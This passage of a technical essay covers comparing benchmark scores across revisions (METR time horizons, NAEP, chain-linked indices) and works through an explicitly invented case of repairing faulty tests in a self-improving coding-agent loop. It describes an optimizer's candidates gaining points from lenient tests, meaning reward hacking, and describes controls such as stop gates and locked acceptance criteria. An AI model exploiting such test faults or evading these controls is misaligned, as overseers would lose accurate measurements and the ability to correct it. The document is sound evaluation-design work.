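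Without such a model, scores on even a well-known index can be hard to compare over time. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had published three named versions of its main index since 2024 and had changed the scale at least five more times without changing the name. After these changes, the same models typically had between 56% and 88% of their earlier scores, so a model with 60 points could have dropped to between 34 and 53 with no change in its abilities. The study linked the versions with item response theory, using 40 tests and ratings. Because the resulting scale has no natural zero, the study set zero at the ability of GPT-4o from May 2024, which had results on 17 of the 40, dating from 2024 to 2026.

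Summarizing ability in a single number assumes that the tests measure roughly the same thing. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. If an index gained coding tests over the years, progress on it could appear to accelerate because the mix of tests had changed. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tries to limit this kind of distortion by giving less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions closely resemble those of others.

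### What the US school assessment learned in 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government survey of what pupils know, shows why an overlap study is worth running. In 1986, the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds were much further below their 1984 level than anyone thought plausible. The 1986 survey reused many of the 1984 questions but put them in different booklets, in a different order and with different timing.

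In 1988, NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of its test to randomly chosen groups of pupils. The groups were alike on average, so any large difference between their results had to come from the tests. The changes in procedure explained much of the fall in scores. The two versions shared questions, but that was not enough to make the two years' scores comparable, because pupils answered the same question differently in a different setting. The operator of an automated improvement loop faces the same risk after changing a time limit, a tool or the instructions around a task, even if the task stays the same.

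NAEP now runs a long-term trend assessment, which changes as little as possible, and a main assessment, which changes to follow new ideas about what schools should teach. In 2009, NAEP introduced new frameworks for reading and science in the main assessment. Special studies found that the new reading results were still comparable with the old ones, so NAEP continued that series. It started a new series for science and tells readers not to compare those results with earlier years.

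### METR's revised time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, has documented a revision of its own test in unusual detail. The test measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

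METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced the first version in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and corrected 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was faulty. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which 102 were unchanged. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also retested some of the old models.

| Model | Old version (minutes) | New version (minutes) | Change |
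|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates were generally within the old margins of error, but they were lower for older models and higher for newer ones, so the revision widened the gap between them. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 34 times as long as that of the later GPT-4 on the old version and 89 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed.

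The stretch also affects the apparent speed of progress. For models since 2023, the doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. Costa estimated the stretch from seven systems measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old scale corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. That alone would shorten 165 days to about 137, so by this estimate most of the apparent acceleration came from the test. The margin of error is wide, running from almost no stretch to nearly twice the estimate.

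For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* takes growth of about tenfold a year as a sign that artificial general intelligence may be only about three years away.

METR handled the revision well in several respects. It published both sets of estimates, and it acknowledged that the new tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so measured a slightly different quantity. Because it had changed its testing software at the same time, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of them did significantly better with the old software. On the new tasks, the estimates for three models barely differed between the two, and METR concluded that the software explained only a small part of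 the change.

The comparison is weakest for the trend that goes back to 2019. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. For the oldest models, it kept the estimates from the first version and joined them to the new ones without converting them. The doubling time for the combined series was 196 days, the same as before, but this overall figure obscures the trend since 2023.

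### Which differences to trust

Some of the largest changes in the table may represent small differences in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Both estimates for GPT-4 lie in that range, where a slight change in measured ability can therefore change the time horizon a lot. By the same reasoning, going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

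The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. Chen and colleagues note a related limit, that a conversion that preserves only the order of the systems can show which is better but not by how much. After a revision, an operator can usually be more confident that a system has improved than that it is improving faster than before.

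Growth rates can still be reliable when an error affects every system equally. For example, if every horizon is 40% too short, the ratio between two of them is still correct. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the human times behind METR's estimates. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A revision does more damage when it affects weak and strong systems differently, as METR's change of tasks and the March 2026 correction of a modelling mistake both did. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

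### Errors that build up over many revisions

A long run may need many revisions. Statisticians who measure inflation face a similar problem because the goods people buy keep changing. They use a method called chain-linking, in which they compare each period's prices with the previous period's and multiply the results. Each comparison covers goods that were on sale in both periods, so no product has to stay on sale for the whole series.

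A chained index can drift even when every link looks reasonable. Suppose tea costs £1, then £2, then £1 again, while coffee costs £2, then £1, then £2. In the first step, the price of tea doubles and that of coffee halves, and the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. In the second step, tea halves and coffee doubles, so the average is again 1.25. Multiplying the two averages gives 1.56, or 56% inflation, although both prices are back where they started. A geometric mean avoids the error here, because the square root of 2 × 0.5 is 1.

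The error that builds up over a chain of test versions depends a lot on whether the errors in the links are random or all go the same way. Suppose each overlap run has a random error of one point. After ten revisions, the typical error in the series is √10, or about three points. If each link instead adds one point that the systems haven't earned, the error after ten revisions is ten points, though no single revision would look suspicious.

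The operator can limit this by also comparing the newest version directly with the first, as the FDA asks device makers to test each update against the original device. To do so, the operator needs to keep a few systems from the start of the run and be able to run them years later. If the direct comparison and the chain differ by more than chance would explain, at least one link in the chain is wrong.

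### Links that preserve old mistakes

A link can also carry an old test's faults into the new series. Suppose two versions are equally hard, but the last five promoted systems each gained five points on the old one by fitting its particular tasks. They average 80 on the old version and 75 on the new one. The operator concludes from the overlap run that the new version is five points harder and adds five points to every later score, which makes the false gain permanent. A later system that should score 75 is recorded at 80.

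For that reason, the systems used for linking should include some that the loop did not select with the old test. Models from outside the run are best. The operator can also draw a random sample from all promoted and rejected candidates. A sample of rejected candidates alone would have the opposite bias, since some of them failed through bad luck. Random sampling doesn't remove fitting to the old test that all the candidates share, such as fitting inherited from a common parent.

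Outside models may have adapted to the test as well. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original data contained only 14 tasks one to four hours long, the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. The topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on similar tasks, perhaps without intending to affect the result.

Leaked tasks distort a link that relies on common tasks. Suppose old systems solved 60% of the common tasks, and new systems solve 80% of them but only 60% of the new tasks. Equating would treat the new systems as 20 points better than the old ones and the new tasks as 20 points harder than the common ones. But if the common tasks were in the new systems' training data, the new systems may not have improved at all.

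An operator can look for this by checking whether any task's difficulty rank has changed. If a task that was among the hardest is now among the easiest, it has probably leaked, or someone has changed it. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a similar principle to compare translations of a test. It aligns the scales using the quarter of the questions whose rank varies least between languages. The check can fail if all the common tasks leak together, because their order may stay the same. The operator would need fresh tasks of known difficulty to notice.

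Setting the difficulty of new tasks by the current system's scores can hide progress completely. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of office work and required that an agent score roughly 40% to 60% on the test tasks before any training. That is sensible for measuring how much an agent learns from training. But if a loop recalibrated its tasks to its current system in every epoch, each new series would start at about 50%, no matter how much the system had improved.

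Zhou and colleagues expanded their benchmark from 120 tasks to 240 within two days and ran their experiments on the combined set, so they did not have to convert any scores. The second half covers different fields from the first, such as healthcare and law instead of finance. Comparing the halves would therefore not separate the difficulty of the tasks from differences between the subjects.

### When to end the series

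The linear formula produces a converted score even if the two tests measure different things. In the earlier example of a coding test that ignored security, agent A scored 90 on the old test and 20 on the new one, and agent B scored 85 and 40. The averages are 87.5 and 30, and the new scores are four times as spread out. The formula therefore converts A's new score of 20 to 85 on the old test, which was B's old score, and B's 40 to 90, which was A's.

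The operator can notice this because the two tests rank the agents in opposite orders. With more systems, a low correlation between the versions suggests that the revision has changed what the test measures. A high correlation doesn't rule that out, because good systems are often better at many things. So the operator also has to read the tasks in both versions and compare what they require.

Even the usual methods can give different answers when the content has changed. MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and has different questions, more answer options and more reasoning. Costa compared six models on both. The new version looked like a simple shift in difficulty on the logit scale, a common one for percentages, where the slope was 0.98. But the slope was 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. Results from six models can't show which scale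 is right, and Costa doesn't treat the two tests as interchangeable.

Conversions between tests become even less reliable when people extend them to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from Epoch's index with internal figures from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A formula fitted to well-specified tasks with automatic scoring can't be relied on for a company's everyday research, though the comparison doesn't show that the index is wrong about benchmarks.

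METR's most recent update also changed the kind of task, as well as the difficulty. Even the suite from January 2026 had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed, and since May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Longer coding tasks can extend an existing series if enough models take both the old and new sets. Tasks that depend on judgement belong in a separate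 series, because adding them to a coding average would lower it without any model getting worse.

When a revision changes what the test measures, the operator should report a break in the series, as NAEP did for science. The old curve ends and a new one begins, with a note giving the date and the reason. The operator can still publish the overlap run, which shows how the same systems did on both tests, but shouldn't convert one score into the other. Readers lose the long record but can still see whether the system has improved since the break.

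### What to keep from each version

All these comparisons depend on material that is easy to save during a run but may be impossible to recover later. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose, as a practical minimum, versioning the evaluator together with the agent, keeping records of rejected candidates, and retaining a fixed set of safety probes. They present much of their advice on promotion as requirements that follow from known failures, and no experiment has yet tested the advice as a whole.

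A score depends on both the agent and the evaluator, so saving only the agent leaves out part of what produced it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) puts both in one numbered bundle with the agent's harness, memory and data. For each round it also freezes the tasks, random seeds, budget and testing procedure. Otherwise, a system may score higher simply because it had more time or more attempts. An operator who rents a model from another company usually can't save the model, so the overlap run has to take place before the supplier withdraws it.

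The operator should keep rejected candidates and the evidence against them. A good link needs a wider range of systems than an archive of winners, which would contain only systems that met the old criteria. Keeping the rejected candidates also lets the operator check whether a faulty test rejected something useful.

Safety probes are tasks that check, for example, whether the agent still refuses harmful requests and asks for confirmation before a risky action. Chen, Feng and colleagues propose running the same probes before and after each change, repeating them after later updates, and comparing the results with a recorded baseline. This catches a gradual decline that a revised safety test might miss because its standard had also changed. Like any other test, the probes can become stale, and passing them then means little. An operator who finds a better probe should add it to the set and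 keep running the old one, so that the old probe's record is not interrupted.

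## One revision worked through from first report to adoption

The following case and the order of its steps are invented. The steps combine methods that researchers, regulators and benchmark maintainers have used separately, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

A loop improves a coding agent that fixes bugs in existing programs. In each round, the optimizer proposes four candidates, and the loop runs each on 1,000 held-out tasks. The best candidate replaces the current system if it solves at least 25 more tasks. The loop reports only the winner, if any, to the optimizer, which practises on separate development tasks from the same source. By round 60, the loop has promoted nine candidates, and the number of held-out tasks solved has risen from 440 to 700.

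Every 30 rounds, a separate team audits the current system on 400 other tasks, using its own tests. Between rounds 30 and 60, the held-out score rose from 61.8% to 70.0%, but the audit score rose only from 60.5% to 61.0%. The optimizer's logs also list development tasks whose tests require things that are not in the instructions.

Luck probably doesn't explain the nine-point gap, which suggests a fault in the tests. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) audited loops that rewrote their own instructions. With 64 unused tasks, a single estimate of the total gain was off by about 6 points, which suggests an error of about 2.4 points with 400. Selection inflated the loops' own final scores by 1 to 5 points when they used 256 tasks, and the inflation should be smaller with 1,000.

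| Step | Who decides | What the optimizer learns | Gaming it blocks | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop promotions | A program stops, a person restarts | The loop has paused | Exploiting the fault further | Analogy with emergency procedures |
| 2. Classify the change | A person, using written classes | Nothing | Passing off a new criterion as maintenance | Analogy with device regulation |
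| 3. Audit a random sample | Reviewers who can't see the verdicts | Nothing | Reporting only faults that cost points | Statistics and real audits |
| 4. Draft without candidate names | An engineer, with help from an agent | Nothing | Fitting the repair to one candidate | Analogy with clinical trials |
| 5. Test and attack the draft | An approver who didn't write it | Nothing | Replacing one loophole with another | Experiments |
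| 6. Score both versions | A program | Nothing | Presenting an easier test as progress | Real benchmark revisions |
| 7. Re-check past promotions | A program, under a rule set beforehand | Which system is current | Keeping gains that came from the fault | Experiments on re-scoring, none on rollback |
| 8. Adopt for future candidates | The approver | The new version's number and starting round | Rescuing a favourite that has already failed | Analogy with constitutional law |
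| 9. Set a review date | The approver | Nothing | Exploiting a test that has gone stale again | Evidence that tests decay, none on the best interval |

### Stopping and classifying

A program stops promotions as soon as the audit result arrives, because the stop has to work without anyone's cooperation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action, from a gate that blocks the action. The operator also pauses new proposals, because each round takes 4,000 agent runs and would produce scores that nobody trusts. The loop reports the pause to the optimizer as a pause, because the optimizer might abandon a good idea if it received a rejection instead.

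People who want tests to stay unchanged during a run would end the run here and start another after the repair. A loop that revises its own evaluators, like the Red Queen system, would continue until its next checkpoint. Supporters of change control would pause, as this operator does. Supporters of entrenchment would also pause, but before the run they would have made sure that neither the optimizer nor a team in a hurry could disable the stop mechanism.

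The stop is the only emergency measure. The operator now has to decide whether the repair is routine, and a real revision suggests one way to tell. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the result as version 2.1. In 12 of the 28, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package. Others had too little memory or time, so the team raised those limits to at least 1.5 times what a known correct solution needed. A program could make both kinds of repair under a standing permission.

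The faults in this case concern which programs count as correct, so the change needs individual approval. Drawing new tasks from the same source would be routine, but the new tasks would have the same faults.

### Auditing 250 results

The operator draws 250 of the current system's 1,000 results at random. Engineers judge each program without knowing whether it passed, and they disagree with the test result in 30 cases. In five of these, a correct program failed because of an unstated requirement, the fault recorded in the optimizer's logs. In the other 25, a program passed although its bug fix had broken another feature, because the tests for those tasks check only that the bug is gone. The logs contained no sign of this more common fault because the optimizer had never lost points for it.

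The 250 sampled results included 25 wrong passes and five wrong failures, a net excess of 20 passes, which made the score eight points too high. The corrected estimate is 62%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.6 points, which is consistent with the audit's 61%. With a sample of 100, the margin would have been 6.3 points, and the check would barely have shown that the score was too high. A sample of 500 would have narrowed the margin to 2.1 points but wouldn't have changed the decision to revise.

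The margin of error covers only sampling error. Reviewers also disagree, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, so a second engineer checks all 30 disputed verdicts.

If the other 750 results resemble the sample, about 90 of them are wrong. An agent can search for them, but it will miss some. Buchanan and colleagues' auditing agents flagged 71.4% of the tasks on the final list of repairs, and 57.1% of their flags were correct. At those rates, an agent here would flag 112 results, 64 of them actually wrong, and miss the other 26 wrong results. The rates may overstate the agents' accuracy, because the agents had helped to draw up the list of repairs.

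The engineers now have 94 faulty tasks, 78 with tests that are too lenient and 16 with incomplete instructions. The engineers' time is the largest cost of the revision. Dan and colleagues needed about two hours for each flagged task when they repaired SWE-bench Pro. At that rate, 250 reviews and 112 checks take 724 hours, or about a week for 20 engineers.

### Drafting and testing the repair

An engineer drafts the repair from the faulty tasks and the disputed programs, with the candidates' names removed. The draft adds tests of existing features to the 78 lenient tasks and states the missing requirement in the other 16. An agent may suggest wording or code. Buchanan and colleagues let their agents propose repairs but not install them. They found that some outside proposals had left the underlying fault in place, for example by only loosening the pattern a test checked for.

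Supporters of self-revising evaluators would let the loop write the repair and install it automatically if it did better on the fixed reference. There is some evidence that this works when the task is narrow enough. *VeriEvolve* (2026) describes a case in which a model failed four times to rewrite a faulty evaluator. It succeeded within two or three attempts once it was given one correct and one incorrect example and limited to a small local change. Each change also had to pass the earlier cases. People who want fixed tests would allow the same draft, but it could take effect only in the next run. Supporters of change control insist that the approver be someone other than the drafter. Supporters of entrenchment would treat these repairs as ordinary changes and protect the rule that drafters can't approve their own work.

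The approver sets the pass marks before seeing any results. The fixed reference contains 60 programs that people labelled before the run, and the engineers add 20 that fix the reported bug but break something else. The repaired tests must do at least as well as the old ones on the original 60 and judge at least 18 of the new 20 correctly. They judge 58 of the original programs and 19 of the new ones correctly, while the old tests judge 57 of the original programs and none of the new ones correctly.

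The next check is to score every reference program twice. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that replayed the correct solution in the agent's database and left the changes there, so the database check passed when the grader scored a failed attempt a second time. Repeating the scoring exposes this kind of fault without needing a person or a model to review the results.

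Then a model other than the optimizer attacks all 94 repaired tasks, trying to pass each one with a program that plainly doesn't do the job. *TestJack* (2026) used such attacks to refute 24 of 42 solutions that a coding benchmark had accepted. It refuted 11 by comparing the task description with the tests, and the other 13 by searching the programs for defects. In the invented case, the attacker passes seven tasks this way. The engineers repair those and repeat the attack, which now finds nothing, though a stronger attacker might still succeed.

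A separate reviewer also tries to refute each repair. This step comes from *SciCode-Verified* (2026), where reviewers had to reproduce the original defect and then argue against the fix. They overturned some fixes, and one correction led to redesigned tests for six later parts of the same problem.

### What it costs to score both versions

The operator now needs to score the starting system and the nine promoted ones on both the old and the new version. It adds 20 randomly chosen rejected candidates and two outside models that the loop never selected. The loop has saved every program that its own candidates wrote, which saves most of the work. If only a test has changed, the operator can re-grade the saved program. If the instructions have changed, the agent has to do the task again because it might now write a different program.

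| Systems | Agent runs | Saved programs to re-grade |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system and nine promoted systems | 160 | 780 |
| 20 rejected candidates | 320 | 1,560 |
| Two outside models | 2,032 | 156 |
| Total | 2,512 | 2,496 |

The comparison takes 2,512 agent runs in total, less than two-thirds of an ordinary round. Without the saved programs, it would take 32,512 runs, or about eight rounds. *CodeAssay* (2026) re-graded every stored program under its old and its audited tests and generated no new programs.

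But re-grading can go badly wrong without any sign of it. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved runs from a customer-service benchmark with a newer evaluator. The evaluator misread the format of four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error. Intended changes also had large effects. New criteria for airline tasks flipped 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction.

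The operator therefore first re-grades the saved programs with the old tests and continues only if the scores match those recorded. It also checks that every program received a grade. Liu found that another leaderboard had graded only about half of one agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures.

Time limits have to stay the same in both versions of the tests. Two harnesses running the same model scored 20 points apart, but most of that gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues gave agents up to 32 times as long. If the operator changed the limits along with the tests, nobody could tell which change had moved the scores.

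The approver sees these results under random labels and signs before learning which system is which. In the invented case, the outside models and the first seven systems lose fewer than ten tasks each, while the last three lose between 32 and 62, so the new version is not simply harder for every system. Every promoted system now has a score on the new version, so no scores need to be converted.

### The two promotions that fail

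The first six promotions still lead their predecessors by at least 25 tasks. The later ones look different.

| System promoted in round | Old version | Lead over predecessor | New version | Lead over predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 618 | 27 | 612 | 26 |
| 41 | 645 | 27 | 606 | −6 |
| 49 | 672 | 27 | 640 | 34 |
| 56 | 700 | 28 | 638 | −2 |

The change promoted in round 41 stopped the agent from running a program's existing tests before handing in its work. The one from round 56 encouraged it to delete old code that got in the way of a fix. The old tests rewarded both changes. That original evidence for promoting them no longer holds, but the new results don't prove that either change did harm. When two equally good systems disagree on 100 tasks, the lead typically varies by about ten in either direction.

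The operator wrote a rule for this before the run, which is to start from the last promotion that still holds and accept the next system that beats it by at least 25 tasks. The system from round 30 holds. The one from round 41 fails, but the one from round 49 beats the round 30 system by 28 tasks, so it holds. The one from round 56 fails, so the loop goes back to the system from round 49.

That system still contains the faulty change from round 41, because the optimizer built the system on the round 41 version. Returning to round 30 would remove the change but also lose a real improvement. The operator leaves the system as it is and lets the optimizer propose restoring the missing check, as an ordinary candidate under the new tests. The Red Queen system would instead erase the old scores and let the search choose again from the whole archive. No experiment has compared these two ways of recovering.

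This re-check can expose promotions that depended on the fault, but it can't confirm the others, because more than 900 of the tasks are unchanged. A system that won the first time partly through luck on those tasks would benefit from that luck again.

Past rejections may be wrong too, and some loops never recheck them. The loop in *GUARD* (2026), for example, reuses a rejected candidate's old scores and never runs it again. In this revision, one of the 20 sampled rejects would have won under the new version. That suggests about 12 among all 231 rejected candidates, although the true number could be anywhere from one to 57. The operator doesn't promote the winning reject, because the highest scorer among many old candidates is likely to have been lucky. The optimizer still can't resubmit exact copies of old candidates, but it may build on rejected ideas again. The operator doesn't reveal which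 candidate looked good.

### Adoption and review

The new version applies to candidates proposed from round 61 onwards. The development tasks receive the same kinds of repair, so the optimizer can learn from them that existing features matter. It doesn't learn which held-out tasks changed. Before release, a program checks that every recorded change is in the new files and that every difference between the old and new files is recorded, as *SciCode-Verified* did. The operator gives the version a number and keeps the old one.

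People who want fixed tests would object to keeping the same 1,000 tasks, because repairs based on results from those tasks void a guarantee like REUSE's. They would draw 1,000 new tasks, repair them in the same way and begin a new run, which is the soundest course if enough new tasks exist. Supporters of self-revising evaluators would keep the same tasks and continue immediately. Supporters of change control could accept the repaired set for a limited time. Supporters of entrenchment would add a delay so that nobody could approve a revision knowing which candidate it would test first.

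This operator uses the repaired set until round 90 and has new tasks ready by then. Any budget for false promotions carries over. The review is also due at round 90, but it happens sooner if the held-out score exceeds the audit score by more than five points. With sets of this size, chance alone would trigger an early review in about 4% of audits. The operator also audits every ten rounds instead of every 30, which takes 400 runs for every 40,000 that the loop uses for selection. At that frequency, the audit could have caught the fault at round 50.

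### If the promotion rule changes instead

Now suppose the tests are sound and someone proposes raising the required lead from 25 tasks to 30. The main question is how many false promotions to accept in exchange for missing fewer real improvements. The operator can estimate both without sampling verdicts, re-grading programs or running an agent. The figures below assume that the candidate and the current system disagree on 100 tasks.

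| Required lead | Chance that a worthless candidate passes | Expected passes among 240 worthless candidates | Chance that a real gain of 25 tasks passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% | 6.8 | 73% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 1.4 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.2% | 0.4 | 34% |

These numbers don't show which rule would produce the best final system. Hu and Tang found that, over a whole run, none of the stricter rules they tried reliably beat keeping the highest scorer. The choice of rule is therefore partly a policy decision, like the cost limit that Ganesan left to a human.

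Replaying the run's history shows only part of what a required lead of 30 would have changed. The candidates promoted in rounds 3 and 7 led by 35 and 32 and would still pass, but the one promoted in round 12 led by 29 and would fail. Every later candidate descended from that one, so the saved scores can't show what the optimizer would have proposed without it.

Testing the new rule is easier than testing new tasks, because a promotion rule is a short program with few possible inputs. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) checked five required properties of its gate on all 72 inputs that could reach it, a complete check that isn't possible for 1,000 programming tasks. One property was that the system under improvement can't edit its own acceptance criteria.

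Past promotions stand when only the rule changes. The tests that supported them were sound, and the promoted systems met the standard in force at the time. Reopening those promotions would also let someone choose a threshold that removes a particular system.

The four views differ less here than on repairing the tasks. Supporters of fixed tests would wait for the next run. Few supporters of self-revising evaluators would let the loop decide, since even the Red Queen system and RuHarness keep their promotion rules fixed. Change control requires an approver who doesn't know which waiting candidates lead by 25 to 29 tasks. Supporters of entrenchment would ask for more than they did for the repairs, perhaps approval by four of five reviewers in each of two epochs.
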